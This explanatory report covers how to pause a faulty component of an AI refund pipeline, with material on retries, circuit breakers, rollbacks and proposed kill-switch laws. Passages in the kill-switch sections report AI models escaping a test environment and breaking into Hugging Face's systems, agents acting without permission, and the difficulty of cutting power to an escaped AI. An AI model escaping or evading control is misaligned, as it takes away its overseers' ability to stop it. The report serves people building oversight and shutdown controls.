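*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) gives a formula for cases where only some attempts fail. If each attempt fails with probability p and a caller retries up to n times, the caller makes 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ attempts on average. With three retries and half of all attempts failing, one layer makes 1.9 attempts on average and three layers make 6.6. During a pause every attempt fails, so p is 1 and three layers normally make 64 attempts, the worst case.

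While a component is paused, the programs between it and the customer repeat their work, even though the calls it never processes don't harm the component itself. In the example, each click makes the server run 4 times and the second program 16 times. If the second program is a language model, the operator pays for 16 answers that never reach the customer.

The formula gives an upper limit on load. Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. When 60 percent of requests failed at three of the services, the formula predicted ten times the normal load, but the simulated load reached only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues rejected the excess requests. Retries still lowered the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4 percent with none to 41.5 percent with three per call.

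Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on software that runs language models, using three open models. Calls arrived at 60 percent of capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then fell back. Callers gave up after two minutes and, in the tests with retries, tried up to three more times. In the largest group of tests, on Qwen2.5-7B, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the burst when callers did not retry. When they did, the system answered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst, because four attempts per call turned a load of 60 percent of capacity into 240 percent.

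Service recovered from a smaller burst, of 1.5 times capacity, despite the retries. It left 54 seconds of work waiting, while the larger burst left about 182 seconds. Calls expired after two minutes, so a call that joined the longer queue expired before its turn came. An operator can therefore compare the backlog, measured in seconds of work, with how long callers will wait.

Cancelling the abandoned calls did not restore service while callers kept retrying. In the runs Zhang and Wang traced, a retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before it timed out. The software started work on it, then cancelled it, and the next retry went to the back of the queue.

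### Slow calls and displaced work

A waiting call holds memory and a connection until it ends. In an example from Google, a service receives 1,000 requests a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 of its 1,000 threads (slots for work in progress) are busy. If 5 percent of requests stop getting answers and each times out after 100 seconds, those requests alone need 5,000 threads. The service can then handle only about 20 percent of its traffic, although the other 95 percent of requests are normal.

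The shop normally has about 24 unflagged requests in progress, since 940 arrive each hour and each takes 90 seconds. If the program that runs the pipeline waited up to ten minutes for each fraud score, turning the scorer off would leave 167 requests waiting at once. A server with room for 100 would fill up six minutes into the pause and start turning customers away.

Pausing one component can also shift its work to another that was running normally. If a router sends 70 percent of questions to a small model and 30 percent to a large one, pausing the small model sends everything to the large one, which then receives about 3.3 times its usual number (100/30). The large model can handle this load only if it was using less than 30 percent of its capacity. If it was using half, it can answer 60 of every 100 questions, and the other 40 wait or fail.

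Google's *Handling Overload* recommends measuring load by the resources requests consume, because some requests need far more than others. If an easy question takes a third as much computing as a hard one, pausing the small model raises the large model's load to 1.8 times its normal level, rather than the 3.3 times you would get by counting requests.

Overloaded servers may crash, and their traffic then goes to the remaining servers. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. An operator who overloads the large model may therefore have to stop most traffic to it, even after restarting the small one.

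### Agents that keep trying

An ordinary program retries as its code dictates, but an agent can also change its plan. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, agents that received a faulty reply most often called a different tool next. tianpan.co's *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that the second tool has its own limits and may be the next to fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found that simple agents made 1.2 extra tool calls after a fault, while agents built to reflect on their failures made 1.8 and recovered less often. Both used models that are now old.

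At worst, the agent never stops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects and confirmed 68 possible endless loops in 47 of them. A quarter of these loops came from retries without a limit. One project kept asking a model for a plan until the program could read the result. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a loop of this kind cost $2,400 over a weekend.

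*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests limiting the number of steps per task, for example to 50, and stopping an agent that repeats the same call with the same inputs or makes no progress. Hou and colleagues add that a limit must cover the whole loop. A cap of three retries on the fraud scorer does little if the orchestrator can restart the step that calls it.

### Time limits and retry budgets

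A time limit caps how long one waiting call can occupy a slot. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends choosing an acceptable share of calls to cut off by mistake, such as 1 in 1,000, and setting the limit to the time in which the other 999 finish. Callers should also pass on the time remaining for the request. If the shop allows two minutes for a request and the retriever uses 50 seconds, the decision model should get the remaining 70.

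Callers that do retry should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all return at once. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) switched 100 conversations at once to a backup model that accepted 15 requests a minute. Every rejected caller tried again after exactly two seconds, which comes to about 3,000 requests a minute, and the proxy crashed. Pandey and Singh then made the delay grow from about one second to 30, with up to a second of randomness.

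Spreading out calls doesn't add capacity, though. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need nearly seven minutes for one reply each. Pandey and Singh found that limit incompatible with their test and reported results for a different backup. Random delays seem to be rare in practice. Mehan and Saluja found them in only one of 113 retry settings from popular Python projects, while 31 percent had no delay.

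A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Google allows three attempts per request and stops a client from retrying once retries make up 10 percent of its requests. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic nearly triple, while adding the 10 percent limit holds it to about 1.1 times normal. Google also lets only the layer directly above the failure retry. That layer then passes up an error meaning "don't retry", which keeps retries from multiplying into the 64 attempts.

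A budget protects the service but leaves some callers without an answer. In Zhang and Wang's main tests, it restored service, but only about half of the calls from the burst ever got an answer, about the same as with no control. When a proxy instead connected each retry to the original call, which was still running, every call got an answer, though some were late. Immediately cancelling abandoned calls broke this method, because retries then had no running call to connect to.

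Retries still help with brief faults. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy for agents that share one supplier account, tested against a simulated supplier. In one test, 82 percent of the agents failed when the proxy only limited how many calls ran at once, and retries were the most important single part of the proxy. Those errors were temporary, however, and *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying an unavailable provider uses up time and money without giving the model any new information. Operators should therefore switch off retries to the paused component and leave them on elsewhere.

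### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can be closed, open or half-open. While it is closed, calls pass through and the software counts failures. Too many failures open it, and every caller then gets a prepared answer immediately. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets a test call through. It closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed, and tests again after ten seconds. Paul and Nandy's breaker opens after five failures in 30 seconds and waits 30 seconds. The shop receives only about eight requests in 30 seconds, so about 60 percent would have to fail for this breaker to open. A rule based on the share of recent calls that failed would suit the shop better.

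How soon a breaker trips also depends on the time limit, because a call that is still waiting hasn't failed yet. With a ten-minute limit, the shop's breaker would count no failures for the first ten minutes of a pause. With a ten-second limit, it would count its fifth failure after about 25 seconds.

In a planned pause, the operator can open the breaker manually and hold it open. Otherwise the breaker would keep sending test calls, up to 120 an hour if it waits 30 seconds between them, and each might be a real customer's request. If engineers were running the scorer in isolation to study its mistakes and had left the connection in place, a test call could succeed and accidentally end the pause.

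The Amazon Builders' Library favours limiting retries with a budget that refills at a fixed rate over using circuit breakers, on the grounds that breakers give a system two modes, which makes it hard to test and can lengthen recovery. In Mehan and Saluja's simulations, a breaker and an adjustable retry budget did about equally well, and neither clearly beat making no retries. Amazon's objection is weaker for a planned pause, because the operator chooses when to change modes and can test both beforehand.

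### Separate pools, short queues and dropped work

Engineers can give each component its own pool of threads, connections and supplier quota, so that calls to a stopped component fill only that component's pool. In the shop, a pool of 10 slots for fraud scores would leave the other 90 free, provided that requests went to the substitute when the pool was full.

Queues need limits too. For steady traffic, Google suggests a queue no longer than half the number of threads, so that a server rejects excess work early. Zhang and Wang found that a cap of 100 calls in the model software restored service quickly, but only 41 percent of the calls from the burst succeeded, fewer than with no cap. A cap in the proxy worked much better when the proxy served the newest calls first, because the oldest callers were about to give up anyway. About 93 percent of calls then succeeded. The shop shouldn't use that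 order for its staff queue, because customers waiting for refunds don't give up after two minutes.

When work still exceeds capacity, operators have to drop some of it. Google labels each request with one of four priorities and rejects the lowest first. Work that a request triggers downstream inherits its priority. The shop could rank refund requests above its weekly retraining job, which can run a day later.

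### Testing five safeguards

Paul and Nandy tested several of these protections by deliberately breaking their six-component test pipeline. They designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their incident study. For example, they swapped the embedding model without warning and added delays in steps of 200 milliseconds. They ran each fault 100 times with each safeguard and 100 times without it.

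| Safeguard | How it works | Measured effect | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breaker | Returns a prepared answer after repeated failures | A failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, and 30 seconds of prepared answers each time it opens |
| Quality gate | Checks output between components, such as whether passages fit the question | Caught 73 percent of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds per request (median) |
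| Isolation | Gives each component its own resources | Share of simultaneous requests affected fell from 78 to 28 percent | 18 percent more peak memory |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether a value or answer makes sense | Caught 81 percent of errors that passed format checks | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
| Typed interface | Enforces the type of data at each boundary | Prevented 92 percent of integration failures | 5 to 15 milliseconds per boundary |

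One of each safeguard would add well under half a second to a 90-second refund request. That delay might be too long for a voice assistant, and Paul and Nandy suggest running quality gates in the background when speed matters. Systems with at least three safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring.

That baseline is weak, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, because many teams already use retries with growing delays. They also tested only one design, not in live use, with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The faults they describe don't include a planned pause. The closest is a slow tool that makes other components wait, which is where a breaker should help most. The results are decent evidence that breakers and separate pools contain failures, but the shop shouldn't expect the same percentages.

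A breaker that counts only error codes does not protect against fluent wrong answers. Web services attach a code to every reply, and 200 means the request succeeded. A language model given irrelevant passages still returns a well-written answer with code 200, so the failure count stays at zero. If an empty list replaces the paused retriever's passages, the breaker around the shop's decision model could still record 1,000 successes an hour. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also count poor quality, such as a low similarity score between the question and the retrieved passages. Their quality gates still missed about a quarter of the silent degradation.

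### What to set before a planned pause

Most of these settings have to be in place before the component stops:

1. **Test whatever will take over the work.** Engineers should raise its load past the expected level until it fails, then check that it recovers. Google warns that code which rarely runs often doesn't work.
2. **Find the hidden retries.** OpenAI's Python software retries twice by default, according to Zhang and Wang, so a program can retry even if nobody wrote code for it.
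3. **Reserve capacity for the substitute.** If it uses the same supplier account as components that are still running, they can exhaust each other's quota.
4. **Open the breaker by hand**, and check that callers get the substitute immediately.
5. **Move the traffic in steps at a quiet hour.** Each step should last longer than the callers' time limit, because timeouts and retries appear only after it expires.
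6. **Decide what to drop.** With the simple rule in place of the fraud scorer, the shop's staff have no spare capacity. The shop could cap their queue at 160 requests, or two hours of work, and flag only the largest refunds once it is full. More fraud would get through, so the manager should agree to the cap in advance.

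## Deciding how far to stop it, and who decides

Once a substitute is ready and the other components are protected from overload, the shop's manager can order engineers to turn off the fraud scorer. They could do this in at least eight ways, which the table lists from mildest to most drastic.

| Stop | What it would mean in the shop | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow it | The scorer handles a tenth of the requests and the substitute handles the rest | It still makes mistakes on its tenth |
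| Ignore its output | The scorer keeps scoring, but only the substitute's results count | The shop pays to run both |
| Remove its power to act | The decision model recommends refunds, and a person releases the money | Staff have to keep up |
| Drain it | The scorer finishes the requests it has and takes no more | It has to finish them correctly |
| Isolate it | Engineers cut its connections and study it on copies of old requests | Every user of the scores loses them at once |
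| Roll it back | Last month's scorer returns | Its old mistakes return too |
| Shut it down | Engineers end its processes and block restarts | The shop may lose unfinished work |
| Stop the whole pipeline | The shop decides no refunds | Another 1,000 customers wait every hour |

The table ranks the stops by how much the component loses, but customers may see no difference between several of them. Whether engineers ignore the scorer's output or shut the scorer down, the shop loses $600 an hour more than normal with the simple rule as the substitute, and $1,800 more with a score fixed at 0. The choice between ignoring the scorer and shutting it down depends on what it could still do if it kept running, and on how soon the shop wants it back.

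Leaving the scorer running but ignoring its output lets engineers compare its results with staff verdicts and see when a repair has worked. This only works if every person and system that uses the output ignores it. The finance team's credit-limit model reads the scorer's log at night, so it would keep using the faulty scores unless someone stopped it from doing so.

Removing an agent's power to act usually means taking away its credentials, the keys and logins that let it use other systems. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access to particular resources. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests credentials that expire. The agent then eventually loses access even if nobody notices a fault.

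*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes narrow and broad ways to intervene at every level of the technology. For example, an operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip in a data centre or the whole building. The paper recommends asking which action would halt the incident with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to verify that it worked.

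### Is it worse to leave it on?

Suppose a faulty scorer still flags 60 requests an hour but catches only 5 frauds. The shop then pays out 35 frauds and loses $2,100 an hour. Replacing the scorer with the simple rule would cut the loss to $1,200 an hour, saving $900. Replacing it with a fixed score of 0 would raise the loss to $2,400 an hour, $300 more than leaving the faulty scorer running.

The rule catches 20 frauds an hour, so switching to it helps only if the scorer catches fewer than that. If the scorer had slipped from 30 to 25, the shop would do better to leave it on during the repair. The rule saves $21,600 over a day-long repair but only $150 over a ten-minute one, and $150 may not justify the risk of a mistake in the switch.

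Delays to honest customers can change the ranking. The faulty scorer flags 60 requests an hour, 55 of them from honest customers. The rule delays 60 honest customers an hour, and a fixed 0 delays none. If each delay costs the shop $10 in lost goodwill, the faulty scorer costs $2,650 an hour, the fixed 0 costs $2,400 and the rule costs $1,800. The fixed 0 is then cheaper than leaving the scorer on, but the rule remains the cheapest option until a delay costs more than $20.

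The manager wouldn't know these figures exactly. Staff would find 5 frauds an hour instead of 30, but flagged requests wait two hours on average, so the drop would show up late. Nobody would see the 35 missed frauds directly, so the manager would have to assume that fraudsters were still trying about 40 times an hour.

An hourly comparison works for the scorer because each mistake costs about $60 and mistakes occur at a fairly steady rate. It would mislead the manager about a payment tool that had begun paying the same refund repeatedly, because the loss could grow until the account was empty. Money sent is hard to recover, so engineers should stop the tool first and work out the costs afterwards.

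Engineers also have to ask whether the component can be trusted to finish its work. Draining suits a healthy component that needs an update. A faulty scorer would put wrong scores on its last requests, so those should go to the rule instead. If an attacker controls a component, draining gives the attacker more time, so engineers should isolate it immediately.

All this suggests using the rule and letting the scorer run with its output ignored. The scorer can't send money or change records, so it does no harm while nobody uses its scores.

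### Knight Capital and the wrong rollback

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty order router, and one attempt to fix the fault made it worse. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

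The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed code for a new type of order on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

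When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders without counting the original orders as filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which triggered Power Peg in the code left on those servers, so more orders went wrong in the same way.

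This was a rollback, which usually seems cautious. But a rollback is safe only if the earlier version works with today's inputs, and the staff couldn't judge that without knowing the cause. Isolating the router by disconnecting it would have stopped the trades whatever the cause. It would also have delayed customers' orders, since the router handled at least one percent of all US share trading. With hindsight, isolation was clearly the better choice, because a delayed order does limited harm, whereas each completed trade added to positions that Knight then had to exit at a loss.

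Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the system wasn't designed to send alerts and staff generally didn't read its messages. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show it.

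The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The shop could similarly make its payment tool halt if it sends more payments than there were requests.

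### A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

Staff at the University of Michigan's hospital had more time to decide. The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

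Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell 35 percent, but alerts rose 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

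Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the extra alerts may have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong's team points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. Hospitals had also designed many of their sepsis responses for bacterial infections, and those responses may not suit COVID-19.

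The model's absence probably did little harm. An earlier study of Michigan patients, described in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, found an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommends, the model identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. Doctors and nurses were already doing most of the detection that a substitute would have to do. But those figures predate the pandemic, and exhausted clinicians might have missed more.

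The decision belonged to the hospital's committee for clinical AI. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter whose signatories include the committee's chair, gives one of the members' reasons. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was scoring patients unlike those used to develop it. The letter describes the model as deactivated, while Wong and colleagues describe a pause in its alerts. Their data include scores up to April 25, so the model seems to have kept scoring patients without alerting anyone.

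Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently before using it in a new clinical setting. They also advise hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report a suspected fault, and to tell them when someone has noted the report. The shop's reviewers are in a similar position to the nurses. They would be the first to see honest customers filling the queue, and they need to be able to tell someone with the authority to act.

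### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Sometimes an outside authority decides, and the operator can choose only the substitute. On June 12, 2026, for example, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the method minor but complied.

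The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It did so because it couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

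Customers had little time. *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, includes a log from a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m. The next attempt, at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive, returned a 404 ("not found") error with a message recommending Opus 4.8. A person could follow that recommendation, but a program would do so only if somebody had already written code for it.

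The effects depended on how each company had built its service:

- **GitLab**, which hosts software projects, still offered Fable 5 in its chat tool. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), the incident report, describes errors for everyone who chose the model and high error rates in related services. Engineers fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the system, and users had to pick another model by hand.
- **GitHub** suspended the model in all versions of its Copilot assistant. An editor's note that GitHub (2026) added to its launch announcement told users that the other Claude models still worked.
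- **Notion**, a workplace app, moved customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically, according to the copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Such agents may run with nobody present to choose a replacement, so an error message would probably have left some of them stopped.

Buying the same model through another company gave no protection. A copy of the AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Anthropic asked AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to revoke access for all users in all regions. The backup needs to be a different model, and it needs to come from a different developer if the stop covers all of a company's models.

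IsDown's log of Claude incidents lists errors on Opus 4.8 at 02:03 UTC, four minutes after Willison's access ended. Extra load from Fable 5's users might have caused them, but the log gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Notion's incident had lasted almost 19 days. After Fable 5 returned, it handed some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company.

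A stop like this is a reason to check aliases and routing before the next one. An alias may hide a stop by sending requests to a different model under the old name, with the old thresholds still in place. OM Concepts, a small consultancy, compares a leading AI model to a payment processor because, in its view, a business can't run without either.

Routers need the same check, since a stopped model may still be on the list of backups. When the routing service LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 over what it described as a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, requests for the model returned a clear error, and the router skipped it both as a first choice and as a backup. The shop should search its default settings, routing lists and backup lists for the name of any model a supplier stops.

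### Who may give the order

When a component comes from a supplier, several parties may be able to stop it. In June, the US government, Anthropic and AWS could each cut off Fable 5, and so could every company that had built a product on it. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer's chief information officer should control the switch for AI inside business software. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control the "intervention owner" and point out that this may not be the developer. An operator should record each component's intervention owner and how to reach them at night.

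The EU AI Act regulates the authority to stop a system most directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or credit. Their developers must give human overseers a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. In the shop, a safe state would mean that no refund is half paid. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

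These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the Act probably doesn't cover the shop's scorer. But the list includes systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, and the finance team's credit-limit model may well be one. That model reads the scorer's log, so a fault in the scorer could oblige the shop to stop the credit-limit model, even if the Act doesn't cover the scorer.

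The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. It also recommends assigning responsibility for using those mechanisms, which Knight had failed to do.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave more specific advice for AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the model that drives it. Named people should be responsible for running each higher-risk agent, with live monitoring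 and the power to intervene. The agency also warned against relying only on safeguards inside the model or agent framework. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

Somebody still has to decide how much evidence to require before a stop. OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert about severe misalignment, meaning a model acting seriously against its developers' intentions. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, describes the company's work towards fully automatic shutdown. A half-hour check would have suited the shop, where a delay in replacing the faulty scorer with the rule costs $450, but at Knight's average rate of loss it would have cost about $300 million.

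The shop could let any engineer on duty switch the scorer to the rule without asking anyone, because the switch is quick to reverse and costs at most $600 an hour more than normal running, even if the alarm is false. Stopping the whole pipeline keeps 1,000 customers an hour waiting, so it should normally need the manager's approval. An engineer who sees money leaving the account with no request behind it should be able to stop the payment tool alone.

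### Should the law require a kill switch?

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require companies that develop powerful AI systems to be able to restrict access to their models, slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

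Other proposals followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, and a House bill would create an "AI emergency button". ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate emergency-button bill. The Kill Switch Act had also stalled by then, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). California's governor meanwhile asked a panel of experts to study a kill switch for advanced AI systems.

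Supporters point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed days before the first bill, in which its experimental models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have had standard emergency shutdown systems for years. Most organisations that use AI agents seem to have nothing comparable. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals that ITPro cites, 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

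A voluntary approach has evidently left many organisations unprepared, which is a fair argument for a legal duty. But the Kill Switch Act would place that duty on developers, while the survey was about users. Even if a supplier can shut down a model within minutes, a shop that relies on the model may still have no safe way to run without it.

The most common objection is that a stop disrupts the services that depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that it could halt business processes overnight and do economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Feldgoise and colleagues agree that broader stops tend to cause more collateral damage, but argue that a serious enough incident may still justify one. If one malicious user is misusing a commercial model, the right response is to block that user's address or account. Stopping an agent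 that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad stops at once.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, raised a different objection in Reason's article, that companies might build what the law requires and then stop competing to be safer. He also doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to end a cyberattack. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) give some support to that doubt in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, which found that US officials couldn't lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. Officials might not know where it was running, and in two recent events backup generators or batteries kept data centres going after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and giving too little detail on how to carry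 out the stop.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a stop, what it would cover and what would justify it. Anthropic's position after the June directive was that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The June stop weakens the argument that having no kill-switch law avoids disruption. The government stopped two models without one, and the stop reached every customer because Anthropic couldn't apply it to fewer. A law that required developers to build narrow stops as well as a complete shutdown could make future orders less disruptive. The Kill Switch Act mentions restricting and slowing models, but its critics are right that an official under pressure might still choose the broadest option.

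The disruption also depends on what the order leaves running. In June, Notion could move its agents to Opus 4.8 because the directive didn't touch that model. If the directive had covered every Claude model, that fallback would have failed along with Fable 5. Barlet advises businesses to avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider.

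## Stopping it without leaving work half done

After someone orders a pause, engineers have to choose when to carry it out. The shop always has about 144 refund requests in progress, about 24 in quick processing and 120 waiting for staff. If engineers remove the fraud scorer at an arbitrary moment, it may be partway through scoring a request. It may also be idle, but a request it has already scored will need it again later, which is harder to notice.

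Researchers who replace parts of running software have studied this problem since 1990. Their criteria also apply to pausing the scorer, which amounts to replacing it with its substitute.

### An idle component may still be needed

*Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues) gives the example of a small website. Its front page requests a token from a login service and passes it to a second program, which calls the login service to verify it. The login service is idle between the two calls. If engineers replaced it then with a version that encrypts tokens differently, the new version would reject a valid token. Replacing it before the first call or after the second would do no harm.

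Baresi and colleagues proved that no program can determine in every case whether a given idle moment is safe. Suppose a component always answers 0. A caller sends it the number 2, sends the answer back to it, and needs a final answer of 0. A new version answers 1 to a 2 and 0 to a 1, so it also gives the right result if it handles both calls. Given any other number, it runs some arbitrary program before answering 0. If engineers swap the versions between the two calls, the new one receives a 0, and the caller gets its answer only if the arbitrary program finishes. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish.

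Engineers therefore use rules that are stricter than necessary. If its assumptions hold, each rule allows pauses only at safe moments, but it sometimes makes people wait when pausing would already be safe.

### Quiescence, tranquillity and version consistency

Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee proposed quiescence in 1990. A component is quiescent when it is idle, every task that might use it has ended, and no new one can begin. To make a component quiescent, engineers block every component that could start such a task, directly or through others, and wait for the existing tasks to finish. They need only a diagram of which components can call which. But the wait lasts until the slowest task finishes, and most of the system accepts no new work during that time.

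Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed tranquillity in 2007 to shorten the wait. They argued that engineers need to wait only for tasks that have used the component and will use it again, and can ignore tasks that have finished with it or haven't used it yet. But the rule covers only a task and the calls it makes directly, so it is safe only if calls further down are independent. On the website, the front page has finished with the login service and the second program hasn't started using it, so tranquillity would allow the swap that breaks the token.

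Version consistency, a method from Baresi and colleagues, follows each request through all the calls it leads to and requires it to use only one version of the component from start to finish. The software marks each request that has used the component and, separately, each request that may still use it. Engineers can replace the component when it is idle and no request has both marks. Leaving a "may still use" mark in place too long only lengthens the wait.

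Engineers can reach that point in three ways. They can wait for it, hold back requests that haven't yet used the component while the others finish, or run the old and new versions side by side and keep each request on the version it started with. Baresi and colleagues prefer the third where possible, because it needn't interrupt anyone. Holding requests back can also cause a deadlock if a held request has locked something that a running one needs.

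All three criteria assume that every task ends in a limited time, that tasks don't interfere with one another, and that both versions work correctly. They also assume that the connections between components stay the same and that the swap takes no time.

### How long the shop would wait

Suppose one program runs the whole pipeline and calls the fraud scorer once per request, and each score takes a second. The middle column below shows the wait in that case. The right-hand column shows what happens if the shop scores flagged requests again after staff review them.

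| Criterion | Scorer called once | Scorer called again after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiescence | 90 minutes, with 1,500 new requests held | The same |
| Tranquillity | A second at most | 90 minutes with new requests held, or a second and unsafe, depending on which program makes the second call |
| Version consistency | A second at most | 90 minutes with new requests held, or no interruption if the old scorer stays on for 90 minutes |

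To reach quiescence, the shop stops accepting requests and waits for those in progress to finish. The 24 in quick processing finish within 90 seconds, but staff need an hour and a half to clear the 120 in their queue, even at their full rate of 80 an hour. If the shop calls the scorer only once per request, waiting for the staff queue is unnecessary, because none of those 120 requests needs the scorer again.

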